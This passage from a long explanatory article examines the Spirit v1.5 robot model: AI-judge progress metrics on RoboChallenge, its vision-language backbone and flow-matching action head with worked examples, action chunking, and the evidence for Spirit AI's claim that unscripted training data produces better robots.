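- Milestone coverage is the furthest quarter of the task that the robot reached. Averaged over many attempts, it gives the share that got to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.
- Maximum progress is the highest point on the curve.
- Path efficiency is the final value times the net gain, divided by the total distance the curve moved up and down.
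- Regression is the average distance between the curve and its highest point so far.
- Stagnation is the share of time steps in which progress hardly changed.

Suppose a robot gets 60% of the way through a task, slips back to 40% and then finishes. The curve moves 0.6 up, 0.2 down and 0.6 up, a total of 1.4, so its path efficiency is 1 × 1/1.4, or 0.71. If the curve has only the four values 0, 0.6, 0.4 and 1, the regression measure is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A RoboChallenge tester might mark the slip as a retry and take off half a point. The AI judge works without predefined stages and also measures how far the robot slipped.

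These measures can distinguish between models with similar success rates. In a simulated task of putting coloured blocks in order, Ji and colleagues found that π0 succeeded in 8% of attempts and another open model, OpenVLA-OFT, in none. But π0 got three quarters of the way in 40% of its attempts, compared with 6% for OpenVLA-OFT.

The judge makes mistakes. Ji and colleagues tested several judges on 1,800 pairs of moments from robot recordings, asking whether the later moment in each pair was a step forward or a step back. The best judge, Robo-Dopamine, was right 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On small changes in footage of real robots, the kind Table30 provides, it was right only 66% of the time. The researchers had also removed ambiguous moments from the test, but a judge has to score them in a full video.

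*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 such judges, including Robo-Dopamine, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The strongest could rank whole attempts well enough to sort good ones from bad. Their moment-by-moment values were less reliable because they tended to track how far along the attempt was, even when that didn't match the state of the task. None of the judges gave a warning when the video lacked the camera angle needed to settle the question. An AI judge is therefore a useful second opinion on which models did better overall, but a weak basis for overturning a human tester's verdict on one attempt.

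PRM-as-a-Judge's *Leaderboard* (2026) applies the five measures to the Table30 videos, with a preview version of Robo-Dopamine as the judge. It ranks models by the share of attempts that reached 100% progress, the closest equivalent to RoboChallenge's success rate. According to BestHub's online article *Why Binary Success Rate Is Obsolete*, DM0 was among the top models for task completion, progress and efficiency. GigaBrain-0.1, another open robot model, reached a similar maximum progress but completed fewer tasks.

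Like the AI judge, the human testers had ranked DM0 above GigaBrain-0.1, with success rates of 62% and 51.67%. That agreement is mildly reassuring about RoboChallenge's grading, but it doesn't show whether Spirit v1.5 would keep its narrower lead over π0.5 under the AI judge.

The project's next report, *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), covers both models but uses videos from another benchmark, RoboDojo. There π0.5 was ahead of Spirit v1.5 on success rate and on every progress measure. The tasks and attempts were different, so the January ranking could still be right for Table30. Ranking the models in the report by success rate also gave a somewhat different order from ranking them by the progress measures. For instance, X-VLA and GalaxeaVLA both succeeded in 2.35% of their attempts on real robots, but X-VLA's maximum progress averaged 37% and GalaxeaVLA's 29%.

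## How does Spirit v1.5 turn images and instructions into movements?

Spirit v1.5 joins two neural networks. The first is a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and normally answers in text. The second, called the action head, turns the first network's internal results into movements. According to Spirit AI's *Spirit-v1.5 (Base)* (2026), the page that accompanies the published weights, the vision-language model is Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and the action head is a diffusion transformer (DiT).

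Spirit AI used an existing vision-language model from Qwen3-VL, a family of open models made by Alibaba's Qwen team. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the family. The "4B" stands for four billion weights, which makes this the second-smallest of six sizes, the largest of which has 235 billion. Robot developers tend to choose small models because they run faster, and the robot has to wait for the network repeatedly during a task.

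Starting with a pretrained vision-language model saves a lot of training. Qwen3-VL can already match the words "white basket" to the right part of a picture before it is trained on any robot data. Spirit AI then had to train the combined model to move an arm.

### One control cycle

In the desk task, Spirit AI's computer receives pictures from the Franka arm's three cameras and the positions of the arm's joints and gripper. The program adds the written instruction to these inputs.

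Qwen3-VL divides each picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It also converts the instruction into tokens. All the tokens then pass through a stack of layers. The language part of the 4B model has 36 layers, according to *VLAFlow* (2026), a study that uses the same network. In each layer, a calculation called attention lets every token take in information from other tokens, so the numbers for "basket" can pick up information from the patches that show the basket. Spirit v1.5 sends the final numbers to the action head instead of using them to write a reply, as a chatbot would.

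Spirit AI's README doesn't explain how the joint positions enter the model. Developers of other models have done this in different ways. π0.5 receives the positions as text alongside the instruction. In *ScaleVLA* (2026), a model with a much larger backbone, a small separate network encodes them for the action head. ("Backbone" is the usual name for the vision-language model inside a VLA.)

The action head starts with a random number for every value in the action chunk. The default chunk in Spirit AI's RoboChallenge code has 60 movements. If each movement is a set of target angles for the Franka's seven joints plus a gripper position, the chunk contains 60 × 8 = 480 numbers. The head adjusts all 480 together over several passes until they form a coherent motion, such as reaching for a mug and closing the gripper around it.

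The program then converts the numbers into the robot's units and sends the movements to RoboChallenge's queue. When the arm has carried them out, the cycle starts again.

### Training a network to remove noise

The simplest action head would output one movement directly, and engineers would train it to match the demonstrations as closely as possible. This works badly when a job can be done well in several ways. Suppose a cup stands between the gripper and the basket, and the operator steers left around it in half of the demonstrations and right in the other half. A network that minimises its average squared error will aim between the two routes and hit the cup.

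Diffusion and flow matching are two related ways to avoid this. Both start from random noise and turn it into an action in small steps, so different noise can lead to different actions. π0.5 and most of the recent models discussed below use flow matching.

To make one training example, the software takes an action chunk from a demonstration, generates a chunk of pure noise of the same size and mixes the two:

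*a*ₜ = *t a*₁ + (1 − *t*) *a*₀

The network receives the mixture and has to predict the direction from the noise to the real action. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), a study of a policy that joins a smaller Qwen3-VL to a diffusion transformer, gives the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as:

*L* = E ‖*v*(*a*ₜ, *t*, *c*) − (*a*₁ − *a*₀)‖²

The symbols mean the following:

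- *a*₁ is the action chunk from the demonstration.
- *a*₀ is the noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- *t* is the share of the real action in the mixture, from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). It is often called the flow time, but it has nothing to do with the robot's clock.
- *a*ₜ is the mixture.
- *c* is the context, which includes the backbone's results for the pictures and the instruction.
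- *v* is the network's prediction, called a velocity because it gives the direction and speed at which the mixture should change.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared length of the error, added up over all the numbers in the chunk.
- E is the average over demonstrations, noise and values of *t*.

As an example with one number instead of 480, suppose the demonstrated action is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and *t* is 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The correct velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the network predicts 1.0, the loss for this example is 0.2² = 0.04, and training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

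### From noise to a movement

When the robot is working, there is no demonstration to mix in, so the program starts with only fresh noise. The network predicts a velocity, and the program moves the noise a small step in that direction. It then repeats the prediction and the step, a method called Euler integration. With ten steps, each one adds a tenth of the predicted velocity.

The cup example can be worked out exactly in one dimension. Let −1 mean passing on the left and +1 passing on the right, with equal numbers of demonstrations of each. Many combinations of noise and action could have produced the same mixture *x*, and a network trained on squared error learns the average velocity over all of them. That average is

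*v* = (*m* − *x*)/(1 − *t*),

where *m* is the average of the demonstrated actions, weighted by how likely each is to have produced *x*. For these two actions, *m* = tanh(*xt*/(1 − *t*)²), a function that stays between −1 and +1.

Suppose the noise happens to be 0.3. The table follows it through ten steps and shows every second one.

| *t* | Current value *x* | Average action *m* | Velocity *v* |
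|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | | |

At first the value drifts towards zero, because pure noise contains no information about which way the operator went. As *t* increases, the fact that the value is slightly positive makes +1 the more likely source, and the velocity grows until the value reaches +1. If the noise had been −0.3, the same calculation would have ended at −1, which also takes the arm around the cup.

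In a real action head, the current pictures also affect the velocity. If a mug blocks the right-hand side, a well-trained network steers nearly all noise to the left. The same process handles every joint and movement in the chunk together, so the elbow and wrist follow the same plan.

π0.5 works this way and uses ten steps. Black and colleagues' formula looks slightly different because the network predicts the noise minus the action, so the program subtracts the prediction instead of adding it. Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0.5*, the paper on that model, set out the full training objective, which also includes a part for text.

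### Does Spirit v1.5 use flow matching?

Spirit v1.5 probably uses flow matching, but neither the README nor the page for the weights states the training objective. The term "diffusion transformer" doesn't identify the objective, because engineers can train this type of network with flow matching or with an older diffusion objective, in which it typically predicts the noise added to the data. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, lists diffusion heads, flow-matching heads and diffusion transformers as separate categories.

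Two facts suggest that Spirit AI chose flow matching. First, Spirit AI acknowledges that its code borrows from openpi, Physical Intelligence's public code. *pi0 / pi0.5 代码阅读笔记*, a Chinese guide to openpi, describes flow matching as openpi's core training method. Second, flow matching has become the usual choice for this kind of head. For example, one of the comparison models in *DIAL* (2026) joins Qwen3-VL to a diffusion transformer trained with flow matching, which is very close to how Spirit AI describes its own model.

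The list of required software doesn't help much. It includes diffusers, a general library for diffusion models that supports both kinds of training.

The choice of objective makes only a modest difference to the robot's behaviour. With either objective, the head starts from noise and can produce one of several good motions instead of averaging them. Flow matching should mainly be faster, because its paths from noise to action tend to be straighter and need fewer steps. Spirit AI's two documents don't give the number of steps either.

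### Why the model outputs 60 movements at once

If the head output only one movement for each new set of pictures, the robot would spend most of its time waiting. The sample demonstration mentioned earlier has 1,672 frames. Suppose the robot makes one movement per frame and each cycle needs 0.3 seconds, an illustrative figure, for the network and the internet connection. With one movement per cycle, the 56-second task would include more than eight minutes of waiting, but with chunks of 60 it would take 28 cycles and include about eight seconds of waiting.

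Chunks also keep the robot to one plan. Each cycle starts from new noise, so a robot that replanned after every tiny movement might start going left around the cup, then switch to the right, and hesitate in front of it. A chunk that covers the whole detour avoids this. Small errors also have fewer chances to build up because the model makes fewer separate decisions.

A long chunk may also help a model without memory on the three-button task, because it can carry the arm past the moment when the pictures look the same. This might partly explain Spirit v1.5's nine successes on that task. Testing the same checkpoint with shorter chunks would show whether it does.

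Carrying out movements in chunks makes the robot slower to react. At the demonstrations' 30 frames per second, a chunk of 60 movements lasts two seconds. If a mug slips just after the cameras take their pictures, the arm will still finish the whole chunk. If a chunk lasts *T* seconds and the network and connection add a delay of *d* seconds, the longest possible reaction time is *T* + 2*d* when the program waits for the arm to finish before requesting new pictures. One delay comes before the chunk starts and the other after the next pictures. For a two-second chunk and a 0.3-second delay, the total is 2.6 seconds.

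Users can change the chunk size in Spirit AI's launch script. If the robot made only the first 20 movements before requesting new pictures, the longest reaction time in this example would fall to about 1.3 seconds. But the task would need 84 cycles instead of 28, and the total waiting time would rise from about eight seconds to 25. Shorter chunks also tend to make the overall motion less consistent, though they allow more precise corrections, which matter when a plug is a few millimetres from its socket.

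Other developers use different chunk lengths. The models in *VLAFlow* output 16 movements at a time. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) uses 32 for a robot with two arms and a moving base. Physical Intelligence's blog post *π0.5* (2025) describes chunks of 50 movements, which last one second because that robot receives 50 commands a second. Spirit v1.5's chunk has only a fifth more movements than π0.5's, but at 30 a second it would last twice as long.

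### How chunks fit the RoboChallenge queue

RoboChallenge's queue suits this kind of model because a whole chunk can go into it at once. The README doesn't give the duration Spirit AI set for each movement, so the two-second figure above is an estimate based on the speed of the recordings.

Entrants can't withdraw queued movements, so sending all 60 commits the arm to the whole chunk. A team that wanted to be able to change course could send ten at a time and hold back the rest. It could also calculate the next chunk while the arm was still moving. This would remove most of the pauses, but the new chunk would have to continue smoothly from wherever the arm was when the chunk arrived.

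Spirit AI seems to have kept to the simpler method, in which the arm stops before each new set of pictures. Its README says the code that checks for test jobs and controls their execution is derived from RoboChallenge's template, which works this way. Stopping is usually good enough for Table30, where most objects stay still unless the robot moves them, but it would work poorly for moving objects, such as something rolling off a table.

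### Spirit v1.5 and π0.5 compared

Both models consist of a vision-language model followed by a network that turns noise into a chunk of movements, though the specific components differ.

| | Spirit v1.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | Gemma language model with the SigLIP image encoder |
| Backbone size | about 4 billion weights | about 3 billion weights |
| Action head | diffusion transformer, size not stated | "action expert" with 300 million weights |
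| Training objective for movements | not stated | discrete tokens first, then flow matching as well |
| Steps from noise to action | not stated | 10 |
| Default chunk | 60 movements | 50 movements |
| Intermediate text step | none described | writes the next subtask before acting |

"Not stated" in the table refers to the README and the page for the weights. Gemma and SigLIP are both from Google.

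The last row is the clearest difference in behaviour. If someone tells π0.5 to clean the kitchen, it first produces a short text such as "pick up the plate" and then the movements for that subtask. Black and colleagues express this as a product of two probabilities:

π(*a*, *s* | *o*, *l*) = π(*a* | *o*, *s*) × π(*s* | *o*, *l*)

Here π is the policy, *o* is what the robot observes, *l* is the overall instruction, *s* is the subtask and *a* is the action chunk. The movements depend on the subtask but not directly on the original instruction, so a wrong subtask leads to the wrong movements. Spirit AI describes its model as producing the next chunk from the observations and the text, with no subtask in between. The subtask step may matter little for a Table30 task with one fixed instruction.

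The training methods the two developers describe also differ. Physical Intelligence first trained π0.5 to output movements as discrete tokens, much as a chatbot outputs words. Black and colleagues found this faster to train but slow to run, because the network produces the tokens one after another. They therefore added the action expert in a second stage and trained it with flow matching. The loss in that stage was the error in predicting text and action tokens plus ten times the flow-matching error. The first stage took 280,000 training steps and the second 80,000.

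Spirit AI overtook π0.5 partly with work its rival had published in openpi, so Spirit v1.5 and π0.5 are less independent than the leaderboard might suggest. Spirit AI thanks the openpi developers in its README but doesn't identify the parts it used. It also credits code from the Qwen team and RoboChallenge. Such borrowing is normal in open-source software.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the newer backbone alone doesn't explain Spirit v1.5's lead. It reports a test of two other models, StarVLA-α and EventVLA, fine-tuned from the same Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. On 42 simulated tasks, they succeeded in 3.2% and 2.8% of attempts, compared with 6.9% for π0.5, which has an older backbone. Unlike π0.5, neither model had robot pre-training before it was fine-tuned. A better vision-language model evidently couldn't make up for that, although it might still help when the robot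 training is equal.

The Table30 result can't isolate the effect of the architecture either. Spirit v1.5 and π0.5 had different training data, and different teams fine-tuned them for the benchmark. A fair test would train both designs on the same recordings and fine-tune them the same way.

### Common choices and open details

Spirit v1.5's published design is mostly conventional. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes nearly all current VLAs as a vision-language model joined to a module that outputs actions, and most recent general-purpose models add a smaller network trained with flow matching or diffusion. *DiMaS* (2026) treats the flow-matching version as the standard design. Developers also swap the parts freely. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* replaces the backbone of the π0.5 design with a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, while *ScaleVLA* attaches a diffusion transformer to a backbone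 of 552 billion weights.

The designs differ more in how they connect the two networks. In π0.5, the action expert runs alongside the backbone, and its tokens can draw on the picture and text tokens at every layer. This gives the expert a lot of information but ties its structure to the backbone's. Ordinary training also uses the errors in the movements to adjust every layer of the backbone.

Many diffusion transformers use cross-attention instead. The backbone runs first, and the action head then extracts the relevant information from its results. *ScaleVLA* alternates cross-attention layers with layers that share information among the movements in the chunk. A cross-attention head is easier to attach to a new backbone, but it can use only the results the backbone passes on.

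In *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) further narrow the connection between the backbone and the action head by adding a fixed set of extra tokens to the backbone's input and passing only those tokens' outputs to the action head. This makes the model faster, but they found that it could still hesitate or move imprecisely. They attributed this to leftover reasoning in those tokens.

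*CogACT2* (2026) instead puts picture, text, joint and action tokens into one action transformer, where they can all affect one another. Spirit AI's label, "DiT action head", would fit several of these arrangements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, for instance, has a diffusion transformer but uses stored results from the backbone's attention layers, much as π0.5 does.

The description of Spirit v1.5 also omits the size of its action head. According to Wang and colleagues, such heads typically hold less than 20% of a model's weights, which would mean under a billion for Spirit v1.5. That is only a rule of thumb, since the head in *Qwen-VLA* (2026) has 1.15 billion weights. The head's size affects speed because, in most of these designs, the backbone runs once per cycle while the head runs at every step from noise to action.

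Programmers can find some of these details in the published files. They can get the size of the action head from the weights, and the code must contain the connection between the networks and the procedure for turning noise into movements, because the model couldn't run without them. But code for running a model doesn't necessarily show how it was trained. Spirit v1.5's developers may have kept the backbone's weights fixed, as the *ScaleVLA* team did, or adjusted them along with the action head. Adjusting them can make the backbone better suited to robot work, but Wang and colleagues warn that training on movements can also erase much of what a vision-language model had learned about pictures and language.

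## Does unscripted data train a better robot model?

Spirit v1.5 shares much of its design with rival models, and Spirit AI largely credits the training data for its results. In its January press release, the company argued that a robot model gains more from a wide range of tasks than from flawless recordings of a few. It made a stronger claim in the title of its technical post, "Clean Data Is the Enemy of Great Robot Foundation Models". In July 2026, a Securities Times headline quoted Spirit AI's chief executive, Han Fengtao, as saying that perfect data can't produce a humanoid robot that does useful work.

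There is fairly good evidence that varied training data helps, but much less that tidy data does harm. Spirit AI has since built its own system for removing faulty recordings.

### Scripted and unscripted recording

In a scripted session, the operator repeats a fixed series of movements, such as picking up a cup and putting it on a coaster, until the recording is clean. Operators at Chinese centres other than Spirit AI's may need more than 50 tries to get one clean movement, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. Gao Yang, Spirit AI's chief scientist, told Reuters that the company's models improved faster on "dirty data" with more varied motions.

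In *具身智能数据“狂飙”，但还未完全实现模型验证* (2026), a reporter for the business news outlet Yicai describes watching this kind of work at a centre run by the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics. An operator steered a robot to pick up a cloth and wipe a hob, which took tens of seconds, then repeated the task several times. The centre's head, Xia Hualin, said a collector records about six hours of data a day, of which three or four pass the quality checks.

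In an unscripted session, the operator gets only a goal, such as tidying a kitchen, and decides how to reach it. One recording may include grasping, twisting, opening containers and using both arms, along with the transitions between these skills. If the operator knocks over a bottle, the recording also shows how to pick it up again.

Those recoveries could raise the robot's success rate. Suppose a job takes 20 movements and the robot slips on 2% of them. If every slip ruins the attempt, the robot will succeed 0.98²⁰ = 67% of the time. If it recovers from half of its slips, the success rate rises to 0.99²⁰ = 82%. A model trained only on flawless runs may never have seen a bottle lying on its side.

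The drawback is that the model learns to copy whatever the operator did. The training method described earlier doesn't mark which movements were mistakes, so the model may learn to knock over the bottle as well as to pick it up.

Unscripted recordings also need more work afterwards. A scripted clip comes with a label, but a person or another AI model has to divide a free-form session into pieces and write an instruction for each. Guo Junliang, who now leads pre-training at Spirit AI, said at a panel hosted by Huxiu in August 2026 that the labels have to match what the model has learned, because a model trained on rich scenes can't make full use of them if it then gets only one very simple phrase per action.

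Spirit AI's own data collection isn't entirely unscripted either. When Reuters visited its Beijing data centre in September, dozens of young people wearing sensors were repeating motions such as opening fridges, unlocking safes and cutting vegetables. They may have varied the motion each time, but this looks closer to the scripted collection Spirit AI criticises than to an unscripted task such as tidying a kitchen.

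### Spirit AI's experiment

To test its idea, Spirit AI pre-trained some models on unscripted data and others on the same amount of scripted data, then fine-tuned them all on new tasks. The models pre-trained on unscripted data learned the new tasks faster and had a lower validation error, which means their predicted movements were closer to those in recordings held back from training.

This is the right kind of experiment, because it changes the data and keeps the budget fixed. But Spirit AI's press release doesn't give the hours of data, the number of new tasks or the size of the improvement, so readers can't tell whether the error fell by 2% or by half, or whether the difference was larger than the variation between two training runs on the same data.

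The comparison also depends on what "same budget" means. If both groups had the same number of recorded hours, the scripted group may have needed more labour, since its operators discard failed tries and reset the scene more often. Equal spending on wages would then have favoured unscripted data even more. But a budget in recorded hours leaves out the cost of labelling free-form sessions.

The experiment also changed two things at once. Unscripted recordings cover more skills and situations than scripted ones, and they contain more mistakes and recoveries. Either difference could have produced the result. To separate them, Spirit AI could remove the mistakes and recoveries from its unscripted recordings, replace the lost hours with similar recordings that have none, and train another model. If that model did just as well, variety would be the cause and the mistakes would be irrelevant. Spirit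 AI's conclusion in the press release was about diversity, a more modest claim than the title of its post.

### Why a lower error may not mean more success

Validation error is popular because developers can measure it without moving a robot and can repeat the test exactly. They show the model images from the held-back recordings and compare its predicted movements with the operator's.

However, the model is never tested on the results of its own mistakes. Each prediction starts from a scene that a person reached, even if the model would have dropped the cup ten seconds earlier. The measure is therefore a poor test of recovery, one of the main skills a model should learn from unscripted data.

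The measure also penalises good alternatives. If the operator steered left around a cup and the model goes right, the error is large even though both routes work. An average can also hide large errors in the movements that matter most. Suppose one model is off by 1 mm on each of 100 movements, while another is off by 0.2 mm on 95 of them and by 3 mm on the five that push a plug into a socket. The second model has the lower average error, at 0.34 mm, but if the socket tolerates only 2 mm of error, the second model will fail and the first will succeed.

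Developers have seen this gap in practice. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1* (2025), written by the team behind that robot model, describes accurate predictions as only one influence on whether a robot succeeds, alongside the hardware, the data collection and the way the model runs on the robot. Guo made a similar point at the Huxiu panel, saying that a chatbot can get a decent mark for an answer that looks reasonable, but a robot that is a few millimetres off may lose control of the whole motion. He said Spirit AI pays more attention to how well a model handles new settings without extra data, and how little data it needs to learn a new skill.

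A lower error still has some value, since a model that predicts movements badly is unlikely to work well. Faster fine-tuning would also help a factory that often changes its tasks, but it matters less on RoboChallenge, where entrants can train for as long as they like before requesting a test.

### From 200,000 hours towards a million

In February 2026, Spirit AI said it had collected more than 200,000 hours of interaction data and planned to pass one million by the end of the year. It didn't say how many of those hours were used to train Spirit v1.5.

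Teleoperation can't easily grow at that rate. Each operator needs a robot, and *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) points out that data grows only in proportion to the hours people work, up to 24 hours per robot per day. Spirit AI therefore turned to wearable and handheld devices that record people doing jobs without a robot. By September, it had around 1,000 contractors across China using these devices at home or in factories.

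One of these devices is a handheld system called uDAS. Sina Tech (新浪科技) reported in *刚刚，具身Scaling Law被改写！500小时跑赢5000小时* (2026) that uDAS records positions to within 1 mm and that the company's Moz1 robot can replay the motions with an error of less than 2 mm. That accuracy matters because the person's arm and the robot's arm have different shapes. Guo said at the panel that ordinary video of people doesn't show how a robot's gripper moves and makes contact, whereas recordings of a person holding a gripper are much closer to what the robot will do.

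The target was ambitious but possible. It required about 800,000 more hours of data in ten months, or 800 from each of 1,000 contractors. Lian He, a vice president at the data supplier Lightwheel, told the Huxiu panel that an experienced collector works eight to ten hours a day but produces usable video for only a third to a half of that time. At that rate, roughly 2.7 to 5 usable hours a day, each contractor would need 160 to 300 working days. About 220 remained in the year, and the company would have needed all 1,000 people working full-time from the start.

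Other companies' datasets were growing just as fast. Yicai's *觅蜂已累计生产超过100万小时高质量无本体数据* (2026) reports that MEgo, the data business of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, announced at the end of August that it had passed one million hours of data, all recorded without robots. MEgo said the data covered more than 10,000 real locations and 50,000 kinds of object.

These totals are hard to compare. Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) put the world's stock of high-quality data for embodied AI at 500,000 hours in early 2026. Spirit AI's February total would have been 40% of that, and MEgo's August total twice as much. Companies and analysts probably define "high quality" differently.

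Spirit AI also said its wearable devices cut the cost of data by 90% compared with teleoperation. MEgo's chief executive, Yao Maoqing, described a smaller saving in Wallstreetcn's *一亿小时，通往物理AI的涌现时刻* (2026). He said recording without a robot usually costs half as much as recording with one, and less than a third as much in some settings. Yao sells this kind of data, so he has no obvious reason to understate the saving. Spirit AI may have cheaper devices or may have left out costs such as labelling, but it published no breakdown.

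Even an accurate count of hours doesn't measure how much a model can learn from the data. Peng Pai, a co-founder of the street-cleaning robot company COWA, told the Huxiu panel that a model might learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres on an empty road at midday, while a single plastic bag at a busy market junction could reveal conflicting sensor readings. Guo agreed that after enough recordings of the same action, further ones add almost nothing.

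### Spirit v1.8 and the return of quality control

On 8 December 2026, Spirit AI released Spirit v1.8 to address what Yicai's *千寻智能全球开源新一代具身基础模型Spirit v1.8* (2026) called "data bloat", meaning more recordings without a matching gain in ability. The company said it had improved the quality, diversity and mix of its training data together.

It measured the effect with a scaling curve, which describes how a model's error falls as its training data grows. Such curves usually follow a power law:

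*E* = *A* × *D*^(−*α*)

Here *E* is the error in predicted movements, *D* is the hours of pre-training data, *A* is a constant and *α* is the exponent. A larger exponent means each increase in data reduces the error more. The exponents in the table come from Sina Tech's report, and the other figures are calculated from the formula.

| | Spirit v1.5 | Spirit v1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent *α* | 0.0278 | 0.0347 |
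| Fall in error with ten times the data | 6.2% | 7.7% |
| Extra data needed for a 7.7% fall | about 18 times | 10 times |

Spirit AI emphasized the largest differences between the two models. Spirit v1.8 had a lower error after 500 hours of pre-training than Spirit v1.5 had after 5,000. The company also estimated that Spirit v1.5 would need about 2.2 million hours to match the error Spirit v1.8 reached after 5,000.

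These ratios are large because both curves are very flat. If Spirit v1.5 needs 440 times as much data to catch up, its error at 5,000 hours is 440^0.0278 = 1.18 times that of Spirit v1.8, so Spirit v1.8's error is about 16% lower. That is a real improvement, but describing it as a difference of two million hours of data makes it sound much larger. The 440-fold estimate also assumes that Spirit v1.5's curve would continue unchanged far beyond 5,000 hours.

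Sina Tech reported that Spirit v1.8's error was still falling at 100,000 hours of data, with no clear sign of levelling off. But at that exponent, halving the error would take roughly 470 million times as much data. Spirit AI therefore has good reason to look for a steeper curve, which Guo had said in August was the company's aim.

Spirit AI now uses software to check its data for missing sensor frames, drifting positions and movements outside the allowed range. A vision-language model then flags irrelevant actions, pointless repetition and recordings that don't match their instructions, and people do a second review. The company reported that 95% of its data passed.

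This is only a partial reversal, because a "clean" recording can mean either that the sensors worked and the label is right, or that the operator followed a script without a slip. Spirit AI now insists on the first and still tries to preserve varied behaviour. But filtering out irrelevant actions and pointless repetition also removes some of what operators do when they work freely, so the company's current practice is more moderate than its slogan.

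Spirit AI also tested Spirit v1.8 on physical robots. In 66 unfamiliar situations with 194 instructions, it reported success rates of 40.4% for Spirit v1.8, 16.0% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and 12.0% for π0.5, after fine-tuning all three with the same amount of Moz1 data. With 20 demonstrations of each new task, the rates on a set of 94 test cases were 62.2%, 39.2% and 27.5%, respectively.

Success on a robot is more convincing than validation error, but Spirit AI ran these tests itself on its own robot, and it had designed uDAS to produce recordings that suit that robot. Spirit v1.8 probably had a large advantage before the shared fine-tuning began. Sina Tech's report of this comparison doesn't include Spirit v1.5 or a model trained on scripted data, so readers can't tell from it how much of the lead came from the new approach to data.

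### What other developers have found

Other groups have tested parts of the argument. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) increased the pre-training data for their model, LingBot-VLA, from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and measured the results on real robots. Both the success rate and the progress score rose across 25 tasks. This is better evidence that more data helps robots do their jobs than a falling prediction error would be. But the experiment varied the amount of data, so it doesn't show whether unscripted data is better than scripted data.

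*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* also supports variety, describing diversity as just as crucial as volume. The GO-1 team found that repeatedly collecting the same demonstration was wasteful and recommends adversarial data collection, in which someone disturbs the scene while the operator is working. The operator has to adapt, so the recording contains recoveries from problems the team chose to introduce.

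*Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) describes a way to plan the variety in training data instead of leaving it to operators. Researchers list the conditions that can change, such as camera position, table height and nearby distracting objects. They then measure how the robot's performance changes with more data on each condition, and collect more where the gain is largest. If performance hardly changes with more table heights but improves steadily with more camera positions, they collect more data from new camera positions.

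This method addresses a weakness in unscripted collection. A person tidying their own kitchen makes many different movements, but always at the same counter and under the same lights. Spirit AI has recruited many people in different places, which can reduce the problem. Even so, rare situations may stay rare in the data unless somebody asks for them.

Zhang Yufeng, chief executive of the robotics company Wujie Dongli (无界动力), gave Yicai different reasons to collect data outside data-collection centres. He said that collectors in the centres work slowly because they have no production targets, and that imitation shops and kitchens lack the randomness of real ones. These reasons support recording in real places, as Spirit AI's contractors do, but they apply to both scripted and unscripted data.

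Training data still needs careful selection. The GO-1 team reported that even successful demonstrations needed careful processing before training. Lian warned the Huxiu panel that repeated or poor recordings can add almost no information and may even contaminate the training data. Xia, whose centre hopes to build a dataset of a million hours, told Yicai it was still unclear whether training on that much data would produce a good model.

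Robot models can also improve by learning from data that didn't come from robots. INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, first used such data to teach its SPEAR-1 model about three-dimensional space. It reported that SPEAR-1 then outperformed the best existing models with 20 times fewer robot demonstrations. Comparing two robot models can therefore be a poor test of their robot data if their earlier training differed.

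Many developers now combine both kinds of data. Yao described the combination as a pyramid. The broad base is cheap, varied recordings for pre-training, the middle is a smaller set of high-quality teleoperated demonstrations for fine-tuning on particular jobs, and the top is experience from robots at work for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* likewise describes pre-training on a large and diverse dataset so that the model would need little data to learn a difficult task.

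Spirit AI follows a similar approach. Guo's version of the pyramid has internet video of people at the bottom, recordings from handheld devices in the middle and robot data at the top. The company collected 100 examples of each type of task to fine-tune Spirit v1.8 for household demonstrations such as making a salad and clearing a counter, as IT Home's *千寻智能开源具身基础模型 Spirit v1.8* (2026) also reported. It disagrees with the rest of the industry mostly about the first stage of training, though several rivals already favour variety there too.

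### Why the RoboChallenge result can't settle the question

Spirit AI linked its first place on RoboChallenge to its unscripted data, but Spirit v1.5 and π0.5 differed in too many ways for the ranking to isolate the effect of either the data or the architecture. Physical Intelligence had also trained π0.5 on a varied mixture, including recordings from many homes, so the ranking didn't compare dirty data with clean data.

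The benchmark's own demonstrations further weaken the link between unscripted data and the model's results, because up to 1,000 recordings of the same job are much closer to scripted data than to recordings of someone freely tidying a kitchen. Spirit AI published a checkpoint fine-tuned specifically for the desk task, so the final stage of training for the model that cleared the desk used this kind of repetitive data.

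A decisive test would train two copies of the same backbone, one on unscripted data and the other on an equal amount of scripted data, then fine-tune both the same way and run them on the same robots. Spirit AI's January experiment included most of these steps, but the published summary compares the models only on validation error, not on robot performance.

Researchers could get a clue more easily from the RoboChallenge videos by counting how often each model slipped and how often it still finished the task. If unscripted pre-training teaches recovery, Spirit v1.5 should recover from a larger share of its slips than π0.5 does. The two models had nearly equal average points for failed attempts, but that average can't be used to test this because it leaves out attempts in which the robot slipped and still finished the task.

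## What was released, and what did other groups find when they tested it?

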